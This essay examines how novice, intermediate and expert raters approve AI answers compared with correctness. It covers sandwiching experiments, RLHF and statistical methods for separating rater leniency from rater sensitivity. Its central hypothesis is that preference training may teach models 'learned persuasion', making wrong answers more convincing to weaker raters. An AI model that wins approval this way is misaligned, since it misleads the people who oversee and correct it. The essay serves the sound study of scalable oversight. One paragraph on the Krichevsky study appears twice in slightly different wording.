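# Comparing novice, intermediate and expert raters to find where approval of AI answers departs from correctness

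## Approval, correctness and the case for comparing raters of different expertise

Companies that build AI language models rely on human raters to read the models' answers and mark the ones they find good. These marks help to grade the model and often to train it. Raters who can't tell a good answer from a bad one approve wrong answers, so the choice of raters probably matters a great deal. One way to study the problem is to show the same answers to people of different expertise and compare what each group approves with what is correct.

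*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes a transcript of one such mistake. A participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologists Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant sensibly put each query to an AI assistant in a new conversation, so that one bad reply would not affect the next. According to the assistant, democratic leadership got the most work out of people. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer is "authoritarian". No specialist took part in the conversation, so the answer key stands in for one, but anyone who knew the study would have rejected the reply. A careful reader might also have noticed that the assistant ranked authoritarian leadership second in one reply and last in the next.

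A larger study found the same pattern in medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 answers from GPT-3, an early language model, then showed a selection to 96 members of the public who did not know where the answers came from. These laypeople judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of answers by real doctors. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians said "maybe" or worse when asked if it was accurate. Some of these answers were therefore doubtful rather than plainly wrong, so the 87% does not measure exactly how often people approve errors. Still, laypeople's approval differed by only eight percentage points between the two groups of AI answers.

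Incidents from ordinary life are harder to use because some of the information is usually missing. Search Engine Journal reported that a Google search summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called "completely incorrect". Google disputes the reporting, and the example includes an expert's verdict but no layperson's. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. This case lacks an expert's verdict on the answer, because his physicians never saw the conversation and could not tell whether the answer was wrong or he misapplied it. An experiment can record the output, the rater's verdict and whether the output was correct.

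### Approval, correctness and checking ability

The *approval rate* is the share of a model's outputs that a group of raters judges correct or acceptable. The *correctness rate* is the share of the same outputs that are correct according to a *reference answer*, a verdict that researchers establish independently of the ratings. The *approval–correctness gap* for one group of raters and one model is the approval rate minus the correctness rate. If novices approve 80% of a model's answers and 60% are correct, their gap is 20 percentage points.

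Experts' approval can also depart from correctness, so using it in place of a reference answer is risky. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Three who did know gave the AI significantly lower marks. The answers were the same, so at least part of the difference came from knowing the source.

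*Checking ability* is how well a rater can tell correct outputs from wrong ones in a given domain, with given time and tools. It depends on the situation as much as the person. A cardiologist has high checking ability for questions about heart drugs but very little for questions about tax law, and less for either when given only thirty seconds. Raters with similar checking ability in one domain form a *rater group*. The design uses novice, intermediate and expert groups, which in medicine might be members of the public, junior doctors and specialists in the relevant field.

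Checking ability is also different from strictness. A rater who rejects every answer never approves an error, but the ratings are useless because they don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease gave higher scores than non-specialist clinicians to a mixed set of ChatGPT and human answers (4.32 against 3.95 out of 5). The specialists may have been too generous, or the answers may have been good and the specialists better able to recognise it. Without a count of correct answers, we can't tell which explanation is right.

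### Why approval matters once models train on it

Raters' mistakes can distort a model's grades, but they matter more because developers also use ratings to train models. This is called *preference training*, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people compare or score a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because having people judge millions of outputs would be too expensive. Finally, developers adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

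This process has no separate measure of correctness. When a rater approves a wrong answer, it gets the same label as a correct one, and the reward model learns to predict a high score for similar answers. The original model then tends to produce more of them. Errors that raters catch get low scores and become rarer.

How strongly preference training pushes a model towards correctness depends on the raters. Suppose, for illustration, that a group approves 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one then raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points, which is a strong incentive to be right. If the group instead approves 75% of wrong answers, the gain is only 20 points, and wording a wrong answer more confidently might achieve most of that gain much more easily. Preference training can make models more accurate when raters know the subject,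 but when they don't, the incentive to be correct weakens and other qualities the raters like have more influence.

The assistant in the leadership example had gone through preference training, but one transcript can't show whether that training contributed to its assured tone.

### Sandwiching

The idea of placing a model between weaker and stronger judges goes back to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on risks from AI. She wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nobody could study this directly, because no system yet outperformed people in every area. Cotra suggested choosing a task where a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so that it is sandwiched between them.

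In the protocol Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts try to get a model to do a task reliably, by training it or by any other means, without help from experts or access to anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts review the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. Medical advice is the standard example. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on a lot of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice. These non-experts are in the position everyone may be in later, when models' knowledge exceeds any specialist's, except that in the experiment experts can still check the result.

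Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, small and weak by present standards. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Most educated adults can answer QuALITY questions if they read the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers gave participants only five. The time limit in effect turned capable readers into novices, which shows that the ability to check answers depends on time.

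Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the assistant's help, then another 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participant with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four participants with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimate | 90.0 | 93.5 |

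People using the assistant scored much higher than the assistant did alone and than they did unaided, but they fell short of the expert estimates (for QuALITY, the estimate comes from readers without a time limit). Participants had developed some decent habits, such as trusting the model on facts but not on arithmetic, and asking for quotations they could look up. They also asked about each answer choice in a separate true-or-false question, the habit that failed in the leadership example.

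The researchers excluded one participant per task from these figures because the two did not fit the role of non-expert. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, far above everyone else and above the model. The exclusion is reasonable given the design, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. The two scores also show how much people labelled "non-expert" can vary.

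Participants' confidence is the part of the experiment closest to the gap between approval and correctness. On MMLU, average confidence without the assistant was 54%, slightly below accuracy. With the assistant, accuracy rose a lot but confidence rose more, to 80%, which was slightly above accuracy. Even on the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 19% of the answers were wrong. On QuALITY, confidence with the assistant was closer to accuracy, at 75% compared with about 77%, plausibly because participants could search the story for the words the assistant mentioned, whereas on MMLU they had no text to check against.

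The experiment measured whether non-experts can get correct answers with help from an unreliable model, and they mostly could. It did not measure how approval varies with expertise. It used an answer key in place of experts, and participants chose their own answers instead of judging the model's. The model received no further training during the experiment, and there was no later version for comparison. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of a more knowledgeable system would not.

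### The early-warning hypothesis

Sandwiching treats non-experts as people who need help, but their ratings might also help detect a problem early. If preference training teaches models to win approval with wrong answers, the raters who are easiest to satisfy should be the first to approve those answers, while experts still catch the errors. A gap between approval and correctness among novices would then be a warning that someone could act on before the experts were fooled too and nobody could detect the errors.

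This is an attractive idea, and it bundles together three claims:

1. The approval–correctness gap is wider among non-experts than among experts.
2. As models change, the gap opens among non-experts first.
3. When it opens there, the cause is *learned persuasion*: a change, brought about by training, that makes a model's wrong outputs more convincing without making its outputs more correct.

Testing the first claim takes only one model and a single round of ratings. The nearest existing study only partly supports the claim, even though it sounds almost true by definition. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians look for factual errors in the same 70 ChatGPT answers to questions about medication. The physician with one year of experience found errors in 32 answers, the one with four years in 23, and the specialist with 23 years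 in 39. They therefore let 54%, 67% and 44% of the answers pass, respectively. The specialist passed the fewest answers, as expected, but the physician with four years of experience passed more than the one with only one year.

With one rater per level, the odd ordering may reflect only individual differences between the three raters. The specialist also found errors in 12 of the 70 answers that human physicians had written, against 4 and 5 for the two juniors, which may mean the specialist was better at spotting errors or just had higher standards. The study had no independent reference answers to settle this. The three raters could also almost always tell which answers came from the chatbot. I would not take the ordering as evidence against the first claim, only as a reason to test it.

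Testing the first claim requires only one model and one round of ratings. Evidence from the closest existing study is mixed, although the claim sounds almost true by definition. In that study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians looked for factual errors in the same 70 ChatGPT answers to medication questions.

 A proper test would put several raters at each level and settle the correct answers beforehand.

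The second claim is about order in time, and it does not follow from the first. Suppose that novices have a gap of 30 points with every release of a model, while the experts' gap grows from 2 points to 10. Novices are worse throughout, but only the experts' gap is growing. To find out which group's gap grows first, researchers need comparable raters and comparable questions across several versions of a model. *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT in patient consultation and image-based preliminary diagnosis* makes a small part of this comparison, with patients and ophthalmologists scoring answers from both ChatGPT-4 and its successor 4o. The patients found the newer model's answers more comprehensive, but the ophthalmologists saw no difference. Quality scores alone can't be used to measure the gap, which also requires a separate count of which answers were correct.

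No published study seems to combine three rater groups, verified answers and successive model releases. One may exist under an unlikely title, since the closest studies are in clinical journals, are described as tests of ChatGPT, and report the comparison of raters as a side result.

The third claim is about cause, which even a perfect measurement of the gap would not establish. The gap among novices could widen because the model has learned to persuade them, or because it has stopped making obvious mistakes and the remaining errors are ones novices would always have missed. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the same model before and after training, including the kinds of errors it makes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues have run a similar experiment, though they acknowledge that they did not study raters of varying ability.

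## How raters are grouped and how the correct answer is established

To compare raters of different ability, researchers choose a domain, sort raters into groups, establish the reference answers, show every group the same outputs without naming the model, and record each rater's verdict and confidence. Most problems come from the grouping and the reference answers. A poor choice in either can create or hide a gap between novices and experts, regardless of how the model behaves.

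### Choosing a domain and sorting the raters

Expertise is narrow, so the domain has to be narrow too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists examined AI answers about papers they had written. One answer described how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. A specialist in language models marked it as lacking crucial detail. The scientist also found it incomplete, but noticed that it got the chronology wrong by leaving out the main test, which had come first. The language-model specialist presumably knew more about how such models go wrong, but that knowledge didn't help in checking how the array had been tested.

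"Medicine" is too broad a domain for a study of medical answers, because a cardiologist and a dermatologist would both count as experts even though one of them would be guessing on many questions. "Drug interactions in heart patients" would be a better choice, though fewer people are qualified to rate the answers.

The easy way to sort raters is by credentials, such as degrees, job titles or years of practice, which are simple to check and don't depend on how anyone rates the outputs. Many studies use only a single credential. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 76 studies in which people judged AI answers about health. Clinician-only panels, which have no novices for comparison, were the most common type in the clinical studies.

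Credentials also only loosely indicate how well someone can check answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a method for building automated graders from expert opinion, calls domain knowledge "necessary but not sufficient". Its selection process favors people whose conclusions get challenged at work, and every candidate works through practice cases before joining a panel.

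The alternative is to give each candidate test items with known answers and group raters by their scores. The items must include plenty of wrong answers, or people who approve everything will score well. The test also has to be long, because a rater who catches half of all errors will catch at least seven out of ten about one time in six, and may land in the expert group by luck. For the same reason, the items used for sorting shouldn't be reused to measure the gap.

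Sorting raters by performance can make the results circular. If people are put in the novice group because they approve wrong answers, that group will naturally approve more wrong answers. The claim that approval departs from correctness first among non-experts is still worth testing. A reasonable compromise is to group raters by credentials, test everyone, and publish the scores. If the groups' scores overlap heavily, the labels are a poor guide to expertise.

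The intermediate group needs the most careful definition because it covers everyone between two extremes. Of the three physicians in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the one with four years of practice approved more answers than the one with a single year. If the four-year physician counts as an intermediate, approval does not fall steadily with expertise. If that physician counts as a novice, the two juniors together approve 61% of answers against the specialist's 44%, which looks like a clear effect of expertise. Researchers who set the boundary after seeing the ratings can choose between these results, so they need to define the group beforehand, for example as raters who have finished medical school but not specialist training, or who catch between 40% and 70% of the errors in the test.

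### Estimating ability without an answer key

Test items with known answers are expensive to produce. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) offered a way to estimate each rater's error rates without such items. They developed it for patient records, where entries may be wrong and the true response may be unavailable.

In the simplest version, each rater approves a fixed share of correct answers (the true approval rate) and a fixed share of wrong ones (the false approval rate). The calculation starts from a rough guess at which answers are correct, typically the majority verdict, and works out each rater's two rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, so that reliable raters count for more, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The revision uses this formula:

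P(correct, given the ratings) = πC / (πC + (1 − π)W)

Here π is the share of all answers that are correct. C is the probability of these ratings if the answer is correct, and W is their probability if it is wrong. C and W are each the product of the probabilities of the individual raters' verdicts.

Suppose half of all answers are correct and raters judge them independently. A specialist approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while two novices each approve 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the specialist rejects an answer and both novices approve it, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 if the answer is correct and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 if it is wrong. The answer therefore has only a 16% chance of being correct, even though two of the three raters approved it.

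Because the method gives every rater two rates instead of a single accuracy score, it can distinguish a strict rater from an able one. Its weakness is that multiplying the rates assumes raters make their mistakes independently. If ten such novices approve the answer and the specialist rejects it, the formula puts the chance that it is correct at 66%. That would be fair if the novices had ten separate reasons for approving, but a persuasive wrong answer is likely to fool many raters for the same reason, such as its confident tone. In that case, the ten approvals should count as little more than one. Worse, when novices outnumber specialists, the initial guess may follow the novices, which makes the specialists look unreliable. Including some items with known answers helps to prevent this.

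Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, places raters and items on one scale, so that the chance of a right verdict rises with the rater's ability and falls with the item's difficulty. This is useful when raters have judged different outputs, since a rater won't look less able just because they were given subtle errors rather than obvious ones. In its standard form, it needs known answers. It also assumes that what is hard for one rater is hard for all, which is doubtful when a pharmacist and a surgeon each know things the other doesn't.

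### A measured separation: GPQA

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues measured the gap between specialists and skilled non-specialists with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists with doctoral-level training in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled non-specialists with unrestricted web access and at least half an hour per question. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks such tests, the specialists got 65% right and the non-specialists 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Excluding mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their score to 74%.

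Lack of time was the only barrier on Bowman and colleagues' reading test, but on GPQA, outsiders scored not far above guessing even after half an hour with a search engine. GPQA is therefore good evidence that stable groups exist in some domains. It is less direct evidence about approval, because these people were answering questions rather than judging a model's answers. Someone who can't work out an answer may still spot a flaw in an explanation, or may find the explanation convincing.

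GPQA is mostly of historical interest for new experiments. Vals AI, in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), reported a top score of 95.45% on the 198 hardest questions as of September 2026, and no longer runs the test on new models. A model with that score gets about nine questions wrong, too few to learn much about who notices errors. It also outscores the specialists, so its score no longer falls between those of non-specialists and specialists.

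### Fixing the reference answers

Experts are the obvious choice to write the reference answers. But if the same experts also form the expert group, their ratings are checked against their own judgments. Their approval rate then equals the correctness rate, so the measured gap is zero however many errors they miss.

The damage spreads to the novices' gap. In this made-up example a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are really correct in both releases:

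| | Experts approve | Novices approve | True gaps (experts, novices) | Gaps with experts' verdicts as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 85 | 90 | 5, 10 | 0, 5 |
| Second release | 90 | 95 | 10, 15 | 0, 5 |

Both groups approve more errors in the second release, but the circular measurement shows no change. If only the experts had got worse, the novices' gap would have appeared to shrink, which is a problem for a measurement meant to give early warning.

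One remedy is to use separate panels, so that nobody who writes the reference answers also rates the AI answers. GPQA worked roughly like this, which is why its specialists could score 65% rather than 100%. Separate panels may still share the same mistakes. If everyone in a profession learned the same outdated dose, the reference panel will record it as correct and the expert raters will approve it.

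Machine-checkable answers avoid this problem. A computer can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof, and the result doesn't depend on who trained whom. But most of what people ask AI models has no such check. Researchers can also fix the answer by construction, as in *Tampered ML* (2026), where validators with graduate-level training in machine learning compared an original research design in the field with a version that the researchers had tampered with. The validators chose blind and picked the original in 123 of 210 cases, or 59%. *Tampered ML* warns against reading this as a measure of human performance on the test. Still, the study could not have produced such a figure if the validators had written the answer key.

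The third remedy is to give the reference panel more time and better sources than any rater gets, because experts working normally miss things. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave ten scientists a structured list of 20 error patterns, the list seemed to help them notice problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and bad citations. A reference panel can work through such a list with the source documents open, while the expert raters get the same few minutes as the other raters. The expert group's gap then measures what experts miss under ordinary conditions.

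### When experts disagree

This assumes that careful experts would agree on an answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented user messages, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising.

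The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the value for correctness, which the rubric defined as conformity with clinical evidence, was 0.204. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers that touched on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

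The lowest figure was for whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the strict rater explained that a high grade required the AI to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. One of the psychiatrists said that there is no objective test for a good response. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, so averaging their scores yields a standard that none of them holds. They doubt that more discussion would help, because one side would have to give up its philosophy.

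The interviews make this explanation convincing for disagreement about the AI's limits, but it may not fully explain disagreement about correctness. The intraclass correlation also falls when answers are of similar quality, and these answers came from capable models and mostly got decent marks. Ratings of the same answer typically lay only about half a point from their average. With three raters, one rater with an unusual standard can also affect the result a lot. Asking a narrower question can solve part of the problem when measuring the gap between approval and correctness. Psychiatrists who disagree about whether an AI must identify itself can presumably agree on whether it did. This measures correctness by a stated rule, not the overall quality of the answer.

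Disagreement can also come from mistakes. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers individually scored each proposal, discussed it in two pairs, then revised their scores. The team tested a researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion. This guards against counting researchers as agreeing merely because one persuaded the other.

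Before discussion they agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The team then also required a clear difference in score, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

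Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to trace 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing relevant earlier work. A reference panel could fix both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Limited time may also have contributed. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the published timetable supports this.

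Keeping only the items on which experts confidently agree gives a cleaner reference, but it discards the hard cases. If a newer model's errors are subtle enough to split the experts, this filter removes them and makes the expert group look more accurate than it is. Researchers who filter should at least report how many outputs they dropped for each model, since a rising number could mean that errors are becoming harder for experts to judge.

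### Collecting verdicts, and what help does to the groups

Once the groups and reference answers are fixed, every group judges the same outputs in random order. Hiding the model's name matters because Shekar and colleagues found that physicians marked an answer down when they knew it came from an AI. Raters shouldn't see one another's verdicts or the reference answers while judging. They mark each output correct or incorrect. If the study uses a five-point scale or allows "unsure", the researchers have to decide in advance what counts as approval. Raters also give their confidence from 0 to 100%, which helps distinguish guesses from firm judgments.

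A study also needs to fix how much time raters have and which tools they can use, because these can change which group a person belongs to. For example, in the first experiment of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people without specialist knowledge each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They got 55% right alone and 71% after talking with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The model alone got 75%.

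With the model's help, novices' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, roughly the level of intermediates. But the researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four, so a person who sided with the model every time would score 75% and catch none of its errors. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had itself switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 40, participants had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. Participants therefore did some real checking, though much less than the rise in accuracy suggests.

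In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants stated their confidence before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of web research. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Participants got 73% right with the suggestions and 74% without them, while the model again scored 75%. The research raised participants' confidence in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. For the questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

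Another ten people did the same task with web search and no AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. This group was small and not randomly assigned. Still, it makes sense that people's scores varied more without the model's answer, since nearly everyone who saw it scored close to the model itself.

This also changes how to interpret the earlier success of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants beat both the model and their own unaided scores. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines those transcripts. On the exam questions, participants did best when they hadn't consulted the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Hard questions probably prompt longer conversations, which would explain part of this. Participants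 may also have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can beat both the model and the unaided person without anyone detecting an error.

A test for sorting raters should count the wrong answers they reject separately from the right answers they accept, and use the same time limit and tools as the experiment.

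## Calculating the gap for each group of raters

A group's approval rate depends on the model's correctness rate (C) and on the group's true and false approval rates (T and F), the shares of correct and of wrong outputs it approves. Every approved output is either correct or wrong, so the approval rate A is the sum of two parts:

A = C·T + (1 − C)·F

Subtracting C from both sides gives the approval–correctness gap:

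A − C = (1 − C)·F − C·(1 − T)

Here (1 − C)·F is the share of all outputs that are errors the group missed, and C·(1 − T) is the share that are correct answers it wrongly rejected. The gap is the first share minus the second, so the two kinds of mistake offset each other. A group that misses 6 errors and rejects 6 correct answers in every 100 outputs has a gap of zero, although 12 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

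Epidemiologists have long used this formula to work out how common a disease is when the screening test makes mistakes, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers. They show that for fixed T and F, the two kinds of mistake cancel exactly when C equals F / (F + 1 − T). Their example is a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its mistakes cancel when the model it grades is right 75% of the time. The judge would approve 66% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 84% from a model that is right 90% of the time. The gap therefore changes with the model's accuracy even if the raters don't change.

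### An invented example with two releases

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model's correctness rate rises from 0.60 to 0.70 between two releases, and novice, intermediate and expert raters judge the outputs of both.

| | T | F | Approval rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 71% → 84% | +11 → +14 |
| Intermediates | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 65% → 75% | +5 → +5 |
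| Experts | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 60% → 68% | 0 → −2 |

With the new release, the false approval rate has risen by 20 points among novices and 10 among intermediates, but the gap has risen by only three points among novices and hasn't changed among intermediates. The gap alone doesn't show how much worse both groups have become at catching errors, because the new release makes fewer of them. Out of every 100 outputs, novices missed 20 of 40 errors before and miss 21 of 30 now. That adds only one point to their gap. The other two points come from wrongly rejecting 7 correct answers instead of 9.

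A better comparison is with the gap unchanged raters would have had. If the novices' T and F had stayed the same, their gap would have shrunk from 11 points to 4.5 because there were fewer errors to miss. The intermediates' gap would have fallen to zero. The gap is still useful for judging how far an approval rate differs from accuracy, but a study of raters over time should report C, T and F separately.

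It also has to measure T and F again for each release, because reusing old values can give a wrong estimate of correctness. The formula can be rearranged to estimate correctness from approval alone: C = (A − F) / (T − F). With the novices' T and F from the first release and their approval rate from the second, this gives (0.84 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50), or 97% correct, when the true figure is 70%.

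The same thing happens with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to multiple-choice exam questions. On biology, one judge's T − F was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones for Gemma but did moderately well for Qwen. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with a single set of rates put the wrong model ahead, with high apparent confidence. There is little reason to expect human raters' error rates to carry over from one model to another any better.

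### Separating poor discrimination from leniency

T and F both rose among the novices. They may now find right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or be more willing to approve any answer, or both. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately.

The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of soundness, and that the rater approves if the impression is strong enough. Correct outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the rater's threshold for approval, measured from the point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

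d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −[z(T) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. A d′ of zero means the rater can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones at all. The value of c is negative for a lenient rater and positive for a strict one.

For the novices in the example, d′ falls from 1.04 to 0.76 and c falls from −0.52 to −0.90, so they discriminate worse and are more lenient. The intermediates change in the same direction but by less (d′ from 1.42 to 1.30, c from −0.33 to −0.52). The experts hardly change, with d′ going from 2.32 to 2.28.

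Most of the 20-point rise in the novices' false approval rate comes from their more lenient criterion. According to the formulas, the rate would have risen from 50% to 65% if only the criterion had moved, and to 56% if only their sensitivity had fallen.

A fall in d′ means that wrong outputs now look more like correct ones, either because the model has learned to be persuasive or because only the subtler errors remain. A fall in c may be unrelated to the errors. For example, novices may have heard that the new release is good, or they may be tired and approving answers without checking them carefully.

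Leniency can be sensible, because a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should approve more readily when more of the answers are correct. At the novices' original sensitivity, the best criterion moves from −0.39 to −0.82 as correctness rises from 60% to 70%, slightly more than the novices' criterion moved. Raters who noticed the improvement could therefore have loosened their standards this much without any persuasion.

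The model could still be the cause, though. If training gives every answer, right or wrong, a more assured tone, T and F both rise and the effect appears mostly in c. Learned persuasion can therefore lower c as well as d′. The split does help in choosing the next experiment. Telling raters how often the model is wrong should correct a criterion that has drifted, but it won't help people who can't see the errors. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar case from industry. Quality inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, and the remedies that work for this would fail if their eyesight were the problem.

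*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to about 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people had first reached a different answer from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and also strict about accepting it. They were probably strict because they had already committed themselves to another answer. Raters who read the model's answer before forming their own have no such commitment, so their c is likely to be different.

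In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could also sort people into low, middle and high performers by their accuracy without AI. They found no systematic differences in how low and high performers used the advice. This is some evidence against assuming that experts are always better judges of AI output, though the AI systems gave yes-or-no predictions, not written answers that could include arguments for their conclusions.

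Both measures assume that impressions of correct and wrong outputs follow normal curves with the same spread, which yes/no verdicts can't test. If wrong outputs vary more, some being absurd and others excellent imitations, d′ will change even when only the criterion has moved. Also, neither measure has a finite value for an expert who catches all 20 errors in a sample, because F is then zero and z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of outputs before calculating each rate, which turns 0 out of 20 into 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%.

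### Comparing the change between groups

The early-warning hypothesis is about novices changing before experts do. A natural measure is the *difference in differences*, the change in the novices' F minus the change in the experts' F:

(0.70 − 0.50) − (0.16 − 0.15) = 0.19, or 19 points

Subtracting the experts' change removes anything that affected both groups equally. If the second batch of questions were harder to check, for example, both rates would rise equally and the difference would stay the same. The subtraction can't remove a change that affects novices alone, such as a shift towards errors that only a specialist could notice.

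Whether both groups changed equally also depends on the scale. Suppose wrong answers become more convincing to both groups by the same amount on the z scale, 0.3. The novices' false approval rate then rises from 50% to 62% and the experts' from 15% to 23%. The difference in differences is about 4 points, even though the z shift was the same, because a given z shift changes a rate near 50% more than a rate near zero. This hardly matters in the invented example, since the novices also moved much further than the experts on the z scale (0.52 against 0.04). Researchers who find a difference of only a few points should check both scales before drawing a conclusion.

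### How many outputs the comparison needs

The difference in differences combines four estimated rates, and each adds its own noise. Only wrong outputs count towards F, so a study of 300 outputs per release has 120 useful ones from the first release and 90 from the second. If each group gives one independent rating per output, the variance of each rate is F(1 − F) divided by the number of wrong outputs, and the four variances add up:

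0.50·0.50/120 + 0.70·0.30/90 + 0.15·0.85/120 + 0.16·0.84/90 ≈ 0.0070

The square root of this is the standard error, about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval around the 19-point estimate runs from roughly 3 to 35 points, which excludes zero, but the true effect could still be very small or very large. A study of this size would fail to detect a true difference of 19 points almost four times in ten.

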